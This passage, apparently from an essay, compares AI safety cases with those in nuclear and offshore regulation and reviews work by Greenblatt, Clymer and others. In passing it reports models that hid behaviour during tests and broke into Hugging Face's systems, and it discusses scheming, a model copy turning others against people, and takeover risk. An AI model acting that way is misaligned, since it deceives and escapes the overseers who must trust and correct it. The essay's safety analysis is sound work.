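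The developer of a general-purpose model rarely knows this much. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that designing for safety is perhaps hardest for frontier AI, and suggest that engineers concentrate on designing safe uses for it. They still include a separate argument about the model itself, because some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting.

This approach would suit a hospital or a carmaker better than a frontier developer. It would also have to treat the developer's own laboratory as a place of use, because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test, before any customer had put them into a product.

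### The charge that AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and neglect hazard analysis during design. They sketch how a developer might handle the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge, because the training data are too vast. It can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, but some harmful answers remain, so it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before replying. Someone in the company must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including any side effects of the training, such as a tendency to flatter users. The developer records each hazard, precaution and decision as it goes.

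Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers define a hazard. Clymer and colleagues limit their analysis to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A safety engineer would treat a model trained towards the wrong goal as a hazard before anyone knew how much damage it could do. A developer that looks only for catastrophes may ignore small failures with the same cause.

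AI researchers have partial answers to this criticism. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, a hazard analysis method that lists how a system's parts could fail and what would follow, but they apply it mainly to the decision to release a model. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers sketch the safety case during design, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that passage but find it brief. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs can continue, which suggests that developers have begun to accept the criticism.

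Joshua Clymer gives a more personal defence in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. He expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him notice that one copy of a model could turn against people and then persuade the other copies, a failure too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. He proposes using a mixture of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. This is one researcher's experience, but it shows safety case work uncovering a hazard, which is what Feakins and colleagues want it to do.

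### Greenblatt's doubts

Greenblatt thinks commercial pressure worsens the bias that comes from having to argue that a system is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review the report and any redactions.

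Greenblatt considers the objection that relying on risk reports gives up the burden of proof. If evidence is scarce, a company that must prove safety has to stop, while one that only has to report risks can continue because nobody has proved danger. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to write bad safety cases rather than stop, and doubts that these would alarm the public enough to stop them. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

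In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt asks whether a company with AI that surpasses the top human experts could show that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25%. He puts the chance of success below 20% if such AI arrives within four years. The company would need to protect its model from the best-equipped governments and rule out scheming.

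His figures show how demanding this is. Even if the evidence turned out unusually favourable, he might still put the chance that the model was scheming at 3%, or odds of about 1 to 32. To reach 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence that cut those odds by a factor of 13, to about 1 to 420. These are personal estimates, and a more optimistic researcher would start from a lower probability but calculate the further evidence needed in the same way.

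Greenblatt also doubts that a company would pause for years because it lacked a safety case. Competitors would overtake it, and he thinks a relatively responsible company might do more good by staying at the frontier. This objection applies mainly to voluntary safety cases, since a regulator with the power to reject safety cases could make all the companies in its jurisdiction wait. Greenblatt concedes that someone much more optimistic about regulation might disagree with him, but he considers strong government action unlikely in the near term.

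Practice has moved some way towards his proposal. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety framework, describes a first risk report of 104 pages, which informs release decisions but does not automatically determine them. Clymer, too, now considers risk reports a better approach for the near term, because safety cases take more work and restrict development more. He suggests that Americans avoid the term "safety case", which they associate with slow nuclear paperwork and European regulation.

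### Whether regulation can create the missing methods

The best reply to all these differences is that the older industries did not begin with mature methods either. If regulators had waited for mature methods, companies would have had less reason to develop them. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that writing safety cases for AI will probably be essential to improving the method.

The history of safety cases shows that regulators can start with imperfect methods and improve them. British nuclear operators had been writing safety cases for more than two decades when the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk in 1988. For the offshore industry, HSE began its database of leaks in the year of the first safety case regulations and added independent verification four years later. Its specialists sent companies hundreds of objections to their safety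 cases while the industry was still learning to write them.

But the industries already understood much of the underlying science. Occidental had reports about the danger of a gas fire, but no inspector insisted that it act on them. High-rise housing, the most recent industry to adopt safety cases, did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, and engineers did not need new fire science to do it.

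Buhl and colleagues expect practice to improve how AI safety cases are written, but they expect that making very capable models safe will require scientific breakthroughs. They do not see this as a reason to postpone safety cases, because a company that cannot justify releasing a dangerous model should not release it. However, they advise decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases, and say regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers what they expect.

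Learning by doing also requires mistakes that people can notice and survive. When the pipe at THORP leaked for months, a steel lining contained the liquid and the operator could investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby want anyone deciding to release an AI system to ask how much harm it could do before they discovered their mistake, and whether they could recover.

Which conditions frontier AI shares depends on the hazard. Clymer thinks developers could already give strong assurance against some misuse of hosted models, because they can pay people to attack the safeguards, watch for ways to evade them, and fix what fails. For AI far beyond human ability, he expects no such assurance for at least five years, because it would be too dangerous for researchers to be wrong many times about a system capable of taking over.

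He does think careful developers could become more than 90% confident in such a system by having each trusted model help establish the safety of the next. Every handover would have to succeed, and if each of ten handovers had a 99% chance of succeeding, the whole chain would have about a 90% chance. ONR's upper level for a serious release from a new reactor is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the nuclear industry, which advocates cite most often, would not come close to accepting an argument that left a one-in-ten chance of disaster.
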